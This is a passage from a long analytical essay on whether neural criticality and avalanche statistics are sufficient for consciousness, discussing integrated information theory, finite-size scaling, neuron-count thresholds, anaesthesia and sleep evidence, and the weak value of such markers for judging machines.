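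On average, Φ behaved much like magnetization, which is high in a cold network and low in a hot one. Φ and magnetization both fluctuated most at a temperature of 1.8. Popiel and colleagues take this shared peak as the sign of a phase transition in Φ.

The result differs from Tagliazucchi's in that the variability of Φ peaked at the critical point, rather than Φ itself. The networks could also have high Φ when they were colder. Popiel and colleagues argue that experience is still "best" at the critical point, because Φ is both large and responsive to changes only there. But in the theory they use, the amount of consciousness depends on Φ and not on how much Φ fluctuates, so a cold network with a steadily high Φ should be at least as conscious as one at the critical point.

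Five units are also very few for a phase transition, which becomes sharp only in a very large system. Popiel and colleagues found similar magnetic behaviour in networks of up to 250 units, but the computation needed for Φ grows so steeply with size that they calculated it only for networks of five. They cite Kim and Lee, who had earlier found that criticality and Φ were correlated in EEG recordings and in a model of coupled oscillators. This is some evidence that the connection also exists in larger systems.

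The agreement between the two models suggests that criticality and integration often occur together, which would explain why criticality is a useful marker in brains. But both models are extremely simple. One follows three short rules, and the other is a magnet with five atoms. Defenders of criticality therefore can't exclude simple systems by also requiring integration, as we would expect from the small network argument.

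### Grids with enormous Φ

The defender could insist on a large amount of integration, since a magnet with five atoms can have only a little. In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a large Φ might be one of many necessary conditions for consciousness, but argues that it can't be sufficient.

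His main example is a machine that evaluates a polynomial. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, it calculates *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, so each output depends on both inputs. With *n* numbers, it calculates *n* outputs that each depend on all the inputs, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. However one divides the machine in two, each part strongly influences the other. With a slight modification to settle an ambiguity in the definition, Aaronson calculates that its Φ is half of the information it contains. If *n* were about 10¹⁴, its Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet DVD players use the same kind of mathematics to correct errors from scratched discs.

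Real circuits can't connect every component to every other, but Aaronson argues that they can still be highly integrated, even if each component has only about three wires. Sparse networks that can't be split into large parts by cutting only a few connections are called expanders, and Aaronson writes that "the brain might be an expander, but not every expander is a brain".

*Giulio Tononi and Me* reports that Tononi accepted the conclusion of Aaronson's calculation, although a supporter of the theory could have dismissed the calculation as out of date because it used an early definition of Φ. In his 14-page reply, Tononi extended the conclusion to a plain square grid of XOR gates, logic gates that output 1 when their two inputs differ. According to the theory, a large enough grid of these gates is conscious, even if it does nothing useful.

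Aaronson adds that the Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. Dividing a grid of a million gates down the middle requires cutting about 1,000 connections, and dividing one of 100 million gates requires cutting about 10,000. A row of gates can be divided with one cut however long it is, so its Φ stays tiny. Under the theory, then, a grid of gates can have a rich experience but a row cannot.

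Tononi gives several reasons to accept this. One is that science often overturns common sense, as it did with the belief that the Sun went round the Earth. Another is that our experience of even a blank wall has a great deal of structure, since every point on it is above or beside others, and near them or far from them. He argues that something physical must account for all those relations, and that a grid has the right layout. The idea is still part of the theory, as Tononi and Boly attribute the experience of space to grid-like connections at the back of the cortex.

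He also argues that the theory explains facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet people who lose it remain conscious. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with each other.

Aaronson's answer to this last argument is the most persuasive part of the exchange. He asks how we know that the cerebellum is unconscious if we may not assume that a grid of XOR gates is. The cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that never reports anything. Patients can tell us that they are still conscious without a cerebellum, but they can't tell us whether it had experiences of its own. So Tononi can't count the cerebellum as a success for the theory while refusing to count the grid as a failure.

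Aaronson replies to the point about the wall that a rope also looks structured, with points to the left and right of each other, yet the theory denies consciousness to a row of gates. He compares the theory to a new thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. We would conclude that the thermometer was faulty, because boiling water and ice are among the examples that give the word "temperature" its meaning. The premise that sandpiles are unconscious is the same kind of judgement.

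A defender of criticality, unlike Tononi, can reply that consciousness requires both integration and criticality. A grid of XOR gates need not be critical. But a sandpile is also a square grid, and dividing it down the middle also cuts a number of connections equal to its width. If someone built a separate circuit for each site and wired it to its neighbours, the resulting system should be critical by design, have many distinguishable arrangements and, by the same rough argument, be more integrated the larger it was. Nobody could calculate its exact Φ at any interesting size, but there is no obvious reason for it to be low.

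### The same sandpile in hardware and software

According to integrated information theory, that hardware sandpile would be very different from a sandpile program on a laptop. In the program, the sites are numbers in memory, and none of them acts directly on its neighbours. The processor fetches, changes and stores each number in turn. The theory applies to the causal structure of the processor and memory, not that of the simulated grid.

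*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a system of simple on-off units with a basic computer that stores a program and simulates that system perfectly. Both are small enough to analyse fully. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the details of one case. The original system has four logic gates and forms a single integrated whole. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates and is not integrated as a whole. It breaks up into small groups of gates whose causal structures are trivial and unrelated to the system they simulate.

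Findlay and colleagues point out that this result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having their experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, had already suspected that real computers would break up in this way, because each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others.

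The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an artificial brain would count as conscious under the theory if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural one. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) attributes to Tononi the view that a neuromorphic computer, whose physical components work like neurons, could be conscious for this reason.

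Cramer's chip is a much better candidate than a laptop, since its neurons are physical circuits that affect one another. Its integration may also rise towards the critical point, simply because reducing the outside input, which brought the network closer to criticality, also left more synapses to connect the neurons to each other. But an analysis would have to include whatever carries the pulses between neurons. If they all passed through a shared digital circuit, that circuit could be a weak point that divides the system into separate parts.

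Whole-minus-sum measures use only the sequence of arrangements a system goes through, so the program and the hardware sandpile get the same score if they go through the same sequence. A defender who wants to exclude simulations must therefore use a causal measure, and then can't cite Tagliazucchi's Φ as direct evidence that criticality produces the required kind of integration.

Whether a computer simulating a sandpile is causally integrated also depends on what counts as a unit. Findlay and colleagues treat the computer's logic gates as its units. Someone who thinks the right computation is sufficient for consciousness could instead choose the program's variables, since those influence each other according to the sandpile rule. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) discusses simulation from this functionalist position.

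*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing five levels for describing a system, including its computations and its intrinsic causal structure. The two sandpiles perform the same computation, so they differ only at the causal level. Someone who thinks the computational level is what matters will see no reason to treat them differently.

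Even if one accepts the causal approach, the integration requirement excludes fewer systems than it first seems to. It rules out the sandpile program, the layered networks and the neurons that only share an input. It probably also rules out real sand, because Tononi and Boly give an avalanche as an example of a loose aggregate with no existence for itself. But it is unclear whether the requirement excludes Cramer's chip, and there is no clear reason for it to exclude a sandpile made of circuits, which would follow the same rule as the program and produce the same avalanches.

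## The reply that scale is also required

A sandpile made of circuits might have only a few hundred sites, and the chip that Cramer and colleagues studied has 32 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion. A defender of criticality can reply that the difference in size is what matters. One reason is that in physics, an exact critical point requires an infinitely large system. Another is that consciousness itself might require a great many units, even if criticality does not.

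### Why no finite system is exactly critical

At a phase transition, some property of a system jumps or changes slope abruptly as a control parameter, such as temperature, varies. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains why this cannot happen in a finite system. Physicists calculate such properties from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of the system. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them does too. A jump or an abrupt change in slope can appear only in the limit of infinitely many units.

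*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) illustrates this with the standard model of a magnet, in which arrows point up or down. With only one arrow, the average direction turns gradually from down to up as an outside magnetic field reverses. As arrows are added, neighbours hold each other in place for longer, so at low temperatures most of the change happens within a narrower range of fields. The change becomes a true jump only in an infinite magnet.

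Avalanches behave similarly. Taylor and colleagues showed that the avalanche sizes in their critical network follow a sum of exponential curves, about 400 of them for a network of 800 neurons. This sum approximates a power law over a limited range. Just above a size of 800, the curve that falls most slowly dominates, and the distribution no longer resembles a power law.

A 32-neuron chip is therefore at most near-critical, but so is a brain. Hesse and Gross (2014), in *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, compared an infinite network with simulated networks of 500 and 100 neurons. In the small networks, weak activity often died out by chance, which blurred the boundary between the quiet and active phases. They expect a brain to have approximately critical properties over a small range of parameters instead of a single critical point. Requiring exact criticality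 for consciousness would therefore rule out brains as well as the chip.

The defender needs a standard that finite systems can meet. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, propose one for ordinary matter, which typically has around 10²³ constituents. They check whether the properties of larger and larger systems converge on those of the infinite system. A large finite system can then have an "incipient" singularity, a change so steep that in practice nobody could tell it from a jump. This standard is sensible, but it makes criticality a matter of degree.

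### How the largest avalanches grow

Under finite-size scaling, the avalanche cutoff grows as a fixed power of the number of units, *N*, and the rescaled curves from systems of different sizes coincide.

The power depends on what stops the largest avalanches. In the network of Taylor and colleagues, an active neuron can activate only inactive ones. If *n* of the *N* neurons are active, a fraction *n*/*N* of the attempts fail, and the branching ratio drops from 1 to 1 − *n*/*N*. A critical avalanche that reaches *n* active units typically lasts about *n* steps and contains about *n*² activations. Over those steps the shortfall adds up to about *n*²/*N*, which is enough to stop the avalanche once *n* is near √*N*. The largest avalanches should therefore have about *N* activations, which agrees with the exact calculation.

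Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation*, studied a model where a unit can take part in several events at once, so no attempt fails because its target is busy. The shortfall is then proportional to (*n*/*N*)², which is much smaller. The total reaches *n*³/*N*² and stops avalanches when *n* is near *N*^(2/3), so the cutoff grows as *N*^(2/3) for duration and *N*^(4/3) for size. They simulated networks of 800 to 12,800 units, a sixteenfold increase over which the largest sizes should grow about fortyfold and the longest durations about sixfold. After rescaling, the tails from all five network sizes fell onto one curve.

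The table puts these results beside those of the sandpile and of the simulations that Cramer and colleagues ran.

| System | Size cutoff grows as | Effect of doubling the units |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Taylor and colleagues | *N* | 2 times as large |
| Model of Kojima and colleagues | *N*^(4/3) | 2.5 times |
| BTW sandpile in two dimensions | *N*^1.35 | 2.5 times |
| Simulated version of the chip's rule | *N*^1.6 | 3 times |
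| Branching process with σ = 0.9 | No growth beyond roughly 200 | None in a large system |

Finite-size scaling is a better test of criticality than a straight line on a logarithmic plot, because it separates the first four rows from the last. But brains have no advantage over sandpiles on this test, since nobody can double the size of a brain, while a programmer can make a simulated sandpile as large as memory allows.

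### The range that a small system allows

If each unit counts only once per avalanche, a system of 32 units can have avalanches of 1 to 32 units. That is a range of about 1.5 powers of ten, since 10^1.5 is roughly 32. A system of 512 units allows about 2.7 powers of ten, and one of 86 billion allows 10.9.

Taylor and colleagues point out that avalanche size has a clear maximum when measured by counting the neurons involved, but not when measured by counting activations, as Cramer and colleagues did. A power law from 32 neurons could therefore cover two powers of ten.

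The short range of avalanche sizes weakens the evidence from small chips. It is hard to distinguish a critical process from one with σ = 0.9 using avalanches of at most 32 units. The 60 electrodes of Beggs and Plenz also allowed a range of only 1.8 powers of ten, but they recorded only part of the tissue, and Plenz and Chialvo expect larger arrays to move the cutoff to larger avalanches. The chip has no larger system beyond the recorded neurons.

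A large brain doesn't necessarily produce avalanches as large as its size allows. Wilting and Priesemann estimated branching ratios of 0.94 to 0.998 for the living cortex. In a simple branching process, those ratios give cutoffs of about 560 and 500,000 activations, far below the roughly 16 billion neurons in a human cortex. If the estimates are right, the cortex's distance from the critical point limits its avalanches long before its size does. In a 32-neuron chip with σ = 0.9, size would be the tighter limit, so the chip would be closer to criticality than the cortex, relative to what its size permits.

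This comparison is rough, because avalanches in a living cortex overlap and its connections are far from random. Still, a defender who appeals to the physics of large systems is taking a risk, because a larger system has to be closer to the critical point to behave as a critical system of its size should.

### A sandpile with 86 billion cells

The defender may drop the physics and say that consciousness requires many units. The number of neurons in the human brain is disputed, though the dispute hardly matters for a comparison with sandpiles. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the usual figure of 86 billion to a study of four men's brains. With so small a sample, the true average could be between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five elderly women's brains, and its data suggest an average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in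 *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure against these criticisms.

Each site of a BTW sandpile at rest holds zero, one, two or three grains, which takes two bits to store. A pile with one site for every neuron in a human brain needs 172 billion bits, or 21.5 gigabytes. Goriely's full range of 61 to 99 billion neurons gives about 15 to 25 gigabytes. During an avalanche a site can briefly hold up to seven grains, so a program that stores every site the same way needs three bits per site, or about 32 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer has.

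The pile would be a square about 293,000 sites wide. Each added grain would cause about three billion topplings on average, so a program running 100 million topplings per second would need half a minute per grain. The pile would still have the required number of units, and each would follow the same rule as the sites of a 3 × 3 grid.

A defender could object that our intuitions about such a pile are worthless. Nobody can picture 86 billion of anything, and someone who inspected a brain neuron by neuron would not see consciousness there either. This is a fair reason to be less confident that the huge pile is unconscious, but it is no reason to think that the pile is conscious. A defender who accepts that the pile might be conscious can also no longer use size to rule out conscious sandpiles.

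Requiring physical units instead of simulated ones does not help either. A gram of iron has about 10²² atoms, more than 100 billion for every neuron in a human brain, and an experimenter can heat it to its critical temperature.

### Conscious beings with fewer neurons

A size requirement also must not exclude anyone who is conscious, including the few people born without a cerebellum. This structure at the back of the brain helps coordinate movement. It makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass but has 80 percent of the brain's neurons, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements.

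*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two people whose brain scans showed no cerebellum at all. One was a 55-year-old accountant who went to her doctors with back pain. She had fallen often throughout her life, and her speech was slurred, but nobody had scanned her head before. The other was a 70-year-old retired mechanic with headaches and worsening balance. His speech and coordination had been poor since childhood.

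These cases don't show that the cerebellum is unimportant. *Small but Mighty* calls it a "neuromyth" that such people have intact abilities, since every well-studied case involved both motor and cognitive impairments. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports mild cognitive impairment in a 26-year-old woman and severe impairment in a 61-year-old man. Both had a small remnant of the cerebellum, which *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes as usual in this condition. But people with these impairments are still conscious, as is clear from the accountant who can describe her back pain.

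If the rest of her brain had a typical number of neurons, she had about 17 billion. This is an estimate, because no one seems to have counted the neurons in such a brain. It suggests that a threshold between 17 and 86 billion neurons would wrongly exclude her. This argument avoids Aaronson's objection to Tononi because it assumes only that people without a cerebellum are conscious, not that the cerebellum itself is unconscious.

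The limit may be much lower if insects are conscious. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons, about one for every 86,000 in a human brain. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers issued in 2024, says there is a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. Nobody has established that bees are conscious, so their case doesn't rule out a threshold of, say, a billion neurons the way the accountant's rules out one of 50 billion. But a defender who chose a billion would be assuming without argument that bees aren't conscious, just to exclude a chip.

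A simulated sandpile can meet each of these thresholds. One with 17 billion sites needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and one with a million needs 250 kilobytes. A minimum size can exclude small systems, but it can't rule out sandpiles in general because anyone can make one larger.

### Whether any threshold could be principled

A precise threshold would be odd. If the minimum were exactly one million neurons, a bee with that number would lose consciousness when a single neuron died. The defender can reasonably reply that the boundary is vague, just as heaps exist although nobody can say how many grains make one. Vagueness explains why there is no exact number, but not why the boundary should lie near a million rather than a thousand or a billion.

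Finite-size scaling might supply a reason to require scale. In a network of *N* units where finite size cuts avalanches off at a size of about *N*, adding units stops enlarging the avalanches once *N* exceeds the cutoff set by the branching ratio. For Wilting and Priesemann's range, this happens somewhere between about 560 and 500,000 units. A threshold chosen this way would at least be based on the dynamics and not on a wish to exclude particular systems. A honeybee would probably meet it and Cramer's chip would not, but a sandpile 1,000 sites wide would also meet it.

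A scale requirement must also specify what to count. Tagliazucchi described a cortex as 998 regions, a neuroscientist might count neurons or synapses, and a chemist could count molecules. The choice is especially awkward for a critical system, which looks statistically the same after every round of the renormalization group. In a two-dimensional system, two rounds of averaging over blocks of 10 × 10 units reduce the count by a factor of 10,000. A theory based on criticality therefore needs some other reason for choosing one count over another.

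Perhaps size matters only because of what it makes possible. A system of *N* on-off units can't have a repertoire with more than *N* bits of entropy, so 32 of them may be too few for anything like human experience. That would make size a condition for *rich* experience, and a theory that already requires richness wouldn't need a separate size requirement. Nor would a theory that already requires integration. Herzog and colleagues imagined a chain of ten billion neurons, which one cut would divide. Eighty-six billion separate coins have an enormous repertoire but no connections at all. It is hard to see how the number of units strengthens the case for consciousness in either system.

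The large sandpile is more troublesome because richness and integration both increase with its size. If its entropy per site matched that of the smaller piles, it would have a repertoire of roughly 145 billion bits. If engineers built it from separate circuits, they would have to cut about 293,000 connections to divide it down the middle. A defender who values size because it brings richness and integration has to explain why this sandpile's size is not enough.

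## Where the positions part and what evidence would decide

The dispute over whether avalanche statistics are enough for consciousness is partly about things researchers can measure, so definitions alone won't settle it. Researchers can test whether avalanches continue when consciousness is absent, and whether criticality still matters once we know how rich and integrated a brain's activity is. It is harder to find out whether a marker that works in people also works in machines, but a simple calculation shows how wrong we could be if we assumed it did.

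### Avalanches in tissue and anaesthetized animals

Critics can use evidence from neurons and brains, as well as sandpiles, to argue against sufficiency. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, which Beggs co-wrote, notes that researchers have found signs of criticality in cultures of separated neurons, in turtle brains removed from the body and in animals under several anaesthetics. It concludes that criticality alone is clearly "not sufficient for conscious awareness" but leaves open whether it is necessary, and suggests that critical dynamics may help to regulate awareness.

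Destexhe and Touboul doubted the avalanche tests because Fontenele and colleagues, who ran the 2019 rat study, had found similar scaling in awake animals, anaesthetized animals and cultures. A critic of sufficiency doesn't have to decide whether the tests are sound, that is, whether the cultures that pass them are really critical. If those cultures are unconscious, passing the tests is not enough for consciousness in either case. That they are unconscious is again a judgement, and a slightly less secure one than for a sandpile, because a culture consists of living neurons.

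*Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches* studied the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In living animals, their spikes formed avalanches during waking but not under anaesthesia. Avalanches also formed in tissue kept alive in a dish. So avalanches seem to be a good marker of waking in these animals, but the tissue is the kind of counterexample that a critic would look for to argue that avalanches are not sufficient for consciousness.

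Experiments on living animals have also produced conflicting results. In one that Gervais and colleagues reviewed, bursts of activity in 12 rats followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5 under deep desflurane anaesthesia, and the power law began to break down as the rats regained consciousness. In another, scale-free activity appeared in three mice only as they recovered from pentobarbital.

*Spike Avalanches Exhibit Universal Dynamics across the Sleep-Wake Cycle* (2011) recorded spikes from the cortex and hippocampus of 14 rats. Avalanche sizes fit a lognormal curve well when the rats behaved freely, and a power law with a cutoff when they were anaesthetized. The anaesthetized rats therefore looked more critical by the simplest avalanche test. The waiting times between avalanches followed a single scaling function in all natural states but not under anaesthesia. Those natural states include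 deep sleep, however, so the waiting times don't separate conscious from unconscious rats either.

Gervais and colleagues summarize what appears to be the same experiment but give the opposite result, with a power law in awake rats and a deviation from it under anaesthesia. Counting studies for and against the link therefore requires checking the original papers.

Some animals also seem to be further from criticality when they are more alert. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons in awake mice spent most of their time firing asynchronously, away from the critical point that the Brazilian team had proposed for its anaesthetized rats. Two members of the team, Copelli and Carelli, accept that this challenges their view. They add that they did not run the mouse experiment, and Copelli suggests that poor sleep might have pushed the mice away from criticality.

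*Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* found something similar in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and awake monkeys. Activity looked critical and had a large repertoire of patterns when neurons were synchronized, which in the monkeys went with long periods of closed eyes. When their eyes were open, it was subcritical and less varied. A monkey looking around is presumably at least as conscious as one dozing. If so, the finding that activity is closer to criticality in the dozing monkey does not fit the weak version of ConCrit, at least in this part of the brain.

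### One macaque, awake and anaesthetized

The macaque recordings in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* allow several tests on the same brain. They come from 128 electrodes on the left hemisphere of one animal, in four sessions. Each session has ten minutes of waking and ten minutes under either propofol or ketamine.

The table gives the range of avalanche sizes that fit a power law in each recording. It also compares the study's measured exponent for how size grows with duration against the value predicted from the other two exponents.

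| Recording | Sizes that fit a power law | Predicted growth exponent | Measured growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, before propofol | 14–316 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Propofol | 2–56 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Awake, before propofol | 13–368 | 2.55 | 1.27 |
| Propofol | 2–40 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| Awake, before ketamine | 16–196 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Ketamine | 6–60 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| Awake, before ketamine | 22–634 | 1.57 | 1.41 |

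The other ketamine recording is missing because the paper gives it the same fitted ranges and exponents as the waking recording before it, which looks like a copying error. This matters for the paper's claim that ketamine preserved the waking range, because in the session without this problem, the range under ketamine ended at 60, much closer to the propofol values than to the waking ones.

Propofol clearly made avalanches smaller and shorter. The power-law range moved towards small avalanches but did not shrink on a logarithmic scale. The largest size in the range is 20 to 28 times the smallest under propofol, and 12 to 29 times the smallest during waking. The paper calls the range that remains under propofol extremely narrow, which is not true on a logarithmic scale.

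Agreement among the exponents does not separate the states any better. The paper averages the sessions and reports as a surprising result that the predicted and measured values agree best under propofol, to within about 11 percent, and worst during waking, when they differ by about 35 percent. But the propofol average combines a prediction that is far too high in one session with one that is too low in the other, so the errors partly cancel. In the individual recordings, the two best and the two worst matches all come from waking. With so few recordings from one animal, this test gives no evidence about whether the animal was conscious.

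A measure called complexity did much better. It is low when activity is perfectly ordered or completely random, and high when a system combines coordination with variety. It fell by about 91 percent under propofol and 35 percent under ketamine, which often leaves people with dream-like experiences. This fits the idea that coordination and variety matter more to consciousness than avalanches do.

### Why the results conflict

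The size of the recorded area may explain part of the conflict. An anaesthetic could leave activity within small patches of cortex largely intact while weakening connections between distant regions. Recordings of single neurons might then look critical even if recordings of the whole cortex changed. The macaque paper raises this possibility and cites earlier work in which propofol impaired large networks but spared local activity.

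A defender could respond by counting only avalanches that can cross the whole system. This would exclude critical patches in an anaesthetized cortex, but not a neuronal culture, since avalanches can cross the entire culture.

Wilting and Priesemann point out that most of the power laws found in awake humans and animals come from coarse signals such as EEG, where neighbouring electrodes can pick up the same neurons. This overlap adds correlations that may produce a power law even if the neurons themselves are subcritical. Spike recordings from awake animals, which have less of this problem, typically show no power law. They attribute the difference between living brains and cultures to how the neurons are connected, or to the culture's lack of outside input. If they are right, there is no reason to expect a culture to be less critical than a living brain.

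Unconscious brains might also produce avalanches in a different way. *Spontaneous neuronal avalanches as a correlate of access consciousness* describes a proposal that a brain in deep sleep or under anaesthesia organizes itself at the edge of bistability, where activity can switch abruptly between two stable levels. The unconscious brain would then have avalanches without being critical in the usual sense. This would help those who tie consciousness to criticality, but it would be another counterexample to the claim that avalanche statistics are enough.

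### What a clean dissociation would look like

Defenders can accept most of these findings and reply that consciousness depends on how far a brain is from the critical point, so it doesn't matter that some signs of criticality survive anaesthesia. The human data support this reply. In the studies up to early 2022 that Gervais and colleagues found, general anaesthesia consistently moved the human brain away from criticality. The one exception was a study of seven people who were only sedated with propofol, so it is hardly a counterexample.

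The claim is testable only if it specifies which critical point to measure distance from, since a brain can be close to one and far from another. Algom and colleagues also suggest that the brain may operate in a Griffiths phase, a whole region of near-critical behaviour that can occur when a network's parts differ. Both ideas are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. If one measure fails to track consciousness, a defender can say that another would have succeeded, or that the conscious and unconscious states were both inside the region.

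Studying sleep is a good way to test the claim without drugs. People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report a dream and sometimes report nothing. Researchers could record EEG before each awakening, calculate one measure of distance from criticality, chosen in advance, and compare the two kinds of awakening within the same sleep stage. If the distance were the same for both, the strong version of ConCrit would be false, because it requires a measurable shift whenever the conscious state changes significantly.

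A small study can miss a real difference, so failing to find one would not be enough to count against the theory. Suppose the branching ratio normally falls by 0.05 between waking and dreamless sleep, and researchers agree beforehand to treat any difference below 0.01 as negligible. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 200 independent awakenings of each kind would reduce the uncertainty in the difference to about ±0.01. A result very close to zero would then be strong evidence against the theory.

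Existing sleep data come close to showing a dissociation between avalanche statistics and consciousness. Gervais and colleagues describe an analysis of 29 whole-night recordings in which avalanches seemed qualitatively unchanged in the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while long-range correlations in time departed from criticality. In another study, of five people with epilepsy, deep sleep appeared closer to criticality than waking. But people sometimes dream in deep sleep, so comparing sleep stages is not the same as comparing conscious people with unconscious ones.

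A direct test of sufficiency would use stimulation or a second drug to restore waking avalanche statistics in anaesthetized people, and ask them afterwards whether they had experienced anything. If they reported no experience, the statistics would not be sufficient even in humans. A defender could object that the participants had experiences and forgot them. Using a drug that has little effect on memory could reduce this worry but not remove it.

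### Whether criticality still matters

Defenders of criticality face a dilemma if they add a requirement such as richness or integration. If simple systems can meet the requirement, as small magnets with a positive Φ do, the original objection applies to the combined criterion. If they can't, the requirement may exclude them on its own, and criticality may contribute nothing. For example, being critical and able to feel pain is sufficient for consciousness, but only because being able to feel pain is sufficient by itself.

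The dilemma doesn't always defeat a defense of criticality, because criticality and another requirement could both be necessary. To show that criticality is necessary, a defender needs an unconscious system that meets the other requirement but is far from criticality. The obvious candidate is a human brain whose activity is rich and integrated but not near-critical. If such brains were conscious, criticality would not be necessary.

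Algom and colleagues describe richness, sensitivity to the system's own states and scale-free dynamics as "constitutive aspects of a single dynamical regime", and say that all three peak at criticality. They also claim that scale-free dynamics cannot arise without enough entropy and feedback. They would therefore reject the idea that the properties compete.

This is too strong as a general claim, because the layered networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues pass strict avalanche tests without any feedback. The properties may still vary together in brains, but that would be because of how brains are built.

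A better answer is that criticality is the mechanism that produces richness and integration. A furnace helps explain why a house is warm, even though electric heaters would warm it just as well. This fits Algom and colleagues' statement that criticality may not be the only route to consciousness. But it also means that richness and integration together would be sufficient, however a system came to have them.

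The same possibility makes correlations between criticality and consciousness hard to interpret. Suppose 90 percent of rich recordings and 10 percent of poor ones come from conscious people, whether or not they are near-critical, and that 80 percent of near-critical recordings are rich, compared with 20 percent of the others. Then 74 percent of near-critical recordings come from conscious people, compared with 26 percent of the others. Criticality looks like a good marker of consciousness, but it adds no information once we know whether a recording is rich.

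Researchers can check for this by comparing recordings that are equally rich, but the available evidence rarely allows it. Gervais and colleagues describe a study of seven people under sevoflurane in which a measure of criticality and an approximation of Φ both reached their lowest values during unresponsiveness. We would expect this result whether criticality produced integration or the drug reduced each separately.

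### Holding avalanches fixed

The properties are easy to separate in a simulation, as the pair of unconnected sandpiles showed for integration and the two 32-unit systems showed for richness. But nobody can tell whether a simulated network is conscious, so to learn which property matters for consciousness, researchers need to study people who can report their experiences.

Researchers could extend the sleep experiment by measuring avalanches in the resting EEG and then using magnetic pulses to obtain the perturbational complexity index (PCI). With enough awakenings, some recordings would nearly match on one measure but differ on the other. If dream reports followed PCI when avalanche statistics matched, and avalanche statistics made no difference when PCI was equal, the case for giving criticality a separate role would be weak. If reports followed avalanche statistics when PCI was equal,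 defenders of that role would have the evidence they need.

The two measures might also turn out to always change together. That would support the claim that the properties they measure emerge together in brains. But engineers could still build a machine with only one of these properties, and we wouldn't know what to conclude about it.

### From patients to machines

We might learn little about machines even from a marker that passed every test in humans. Suppose 90 percent of conscious people and 20 percent of unconscious people pass some avalanche test. We then apply it to 10,000 machines, of which we estimate 1 percent are conscious. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works, and the 1 percent is especially hard to justify.

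If machines pass at the same rates as people, then 90 of the 100 conscious machines pass, and so do 1,980 of the 9,900 unconscious ones. Passing therefore raises a machine's chance of being conscious from 1 percent to 4.3 percent, so a machine that passes is still very probably unconscious.

The rates may be quite different for machines, because designers can tune a machine to pass. The table shows what happens if 85 percent of unconscious machines pass.

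| Assumption | Conscious machines that pass | Unconscious machines that pass | Chance that a passing machine is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pass rates as in people | 90 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 4.3% |
| Designers tune most machines | 90 of 100 | 8,415 of 9,900 | 1.06% |
| Designers tune most machines, and few conscious ones pass | 30 of 100 | 8,415 of 9,900 | 0.36% |

In the second row, passing raises the probability that a machine is conscious only from 1 to 1.06 percent. The test still detects 90 percent of conscious machines, but it is nearly useless because unconscious machines pass almost as often. The ratio of the two pass rates, which determines how much passing raises the probability, falls from 4.5 to about 1.06.

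The last row drops the assumption that conscious machines would usually be near-critical. If a machine could be conscious without being near-critical, only 30 percent of conscious machines might pass, and passing would then be evidence against consciousness.

Tuning a network towards criticality is not difficult. Cramer and colleagues did it by reducing outside input to their chip, and Vock and Meisel did it with a rule that adjusts connections. Neither group was trying to make a machine look conscious. Engineers may want near-critical networks because they perform better on some tasks, so many machines could pass a test based on avalanche statistics without anyone designing them to pass it.

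Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA*, gave a network of 10,000 spiking neurons "awake" and "anaesthetized" settings. Four-fifths of the neurons are excitatory. They designed the network for a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. To imitate deep anaesthesia, they made inhibition 3.5 times as strong and much longer-lasting, and reduced the background input.

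In simulations of the network's awake setting, avalanche sizes had an exponent of 1.49 and the branching ratio was near one. Under simulated anaesthesia, the branching ratio fell and large avalanches disappeared. The chip's memory allowed only about seven synapses per neuron, so Wang and colleagues had to set the awake firing rate at around 20 spikes per second to keep the network critical. They give 2 to 5 spikes per second as the realistic range for mammalian cortex.

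They present the network as a model of anaesthesia, and nothing in their work suggests that its awake setting is conscious. But someone who applied the human marker without knowing how the settings were chosen might conclude that the network woke up when its inhibition was weakened.

The avalanche results are shaky. Wang and colleagues compared the power law only with an exponential, which also fitted closely. At the awake firing rate, the 10,000 neurons would produce more than 200 spikes per millisecond step, so it is unclear how the analysis found the silent gaps that separate avalanches. But these problems do little to help the case for using avalanches as a test for machines, because a flawed analysis can also produce a pass.

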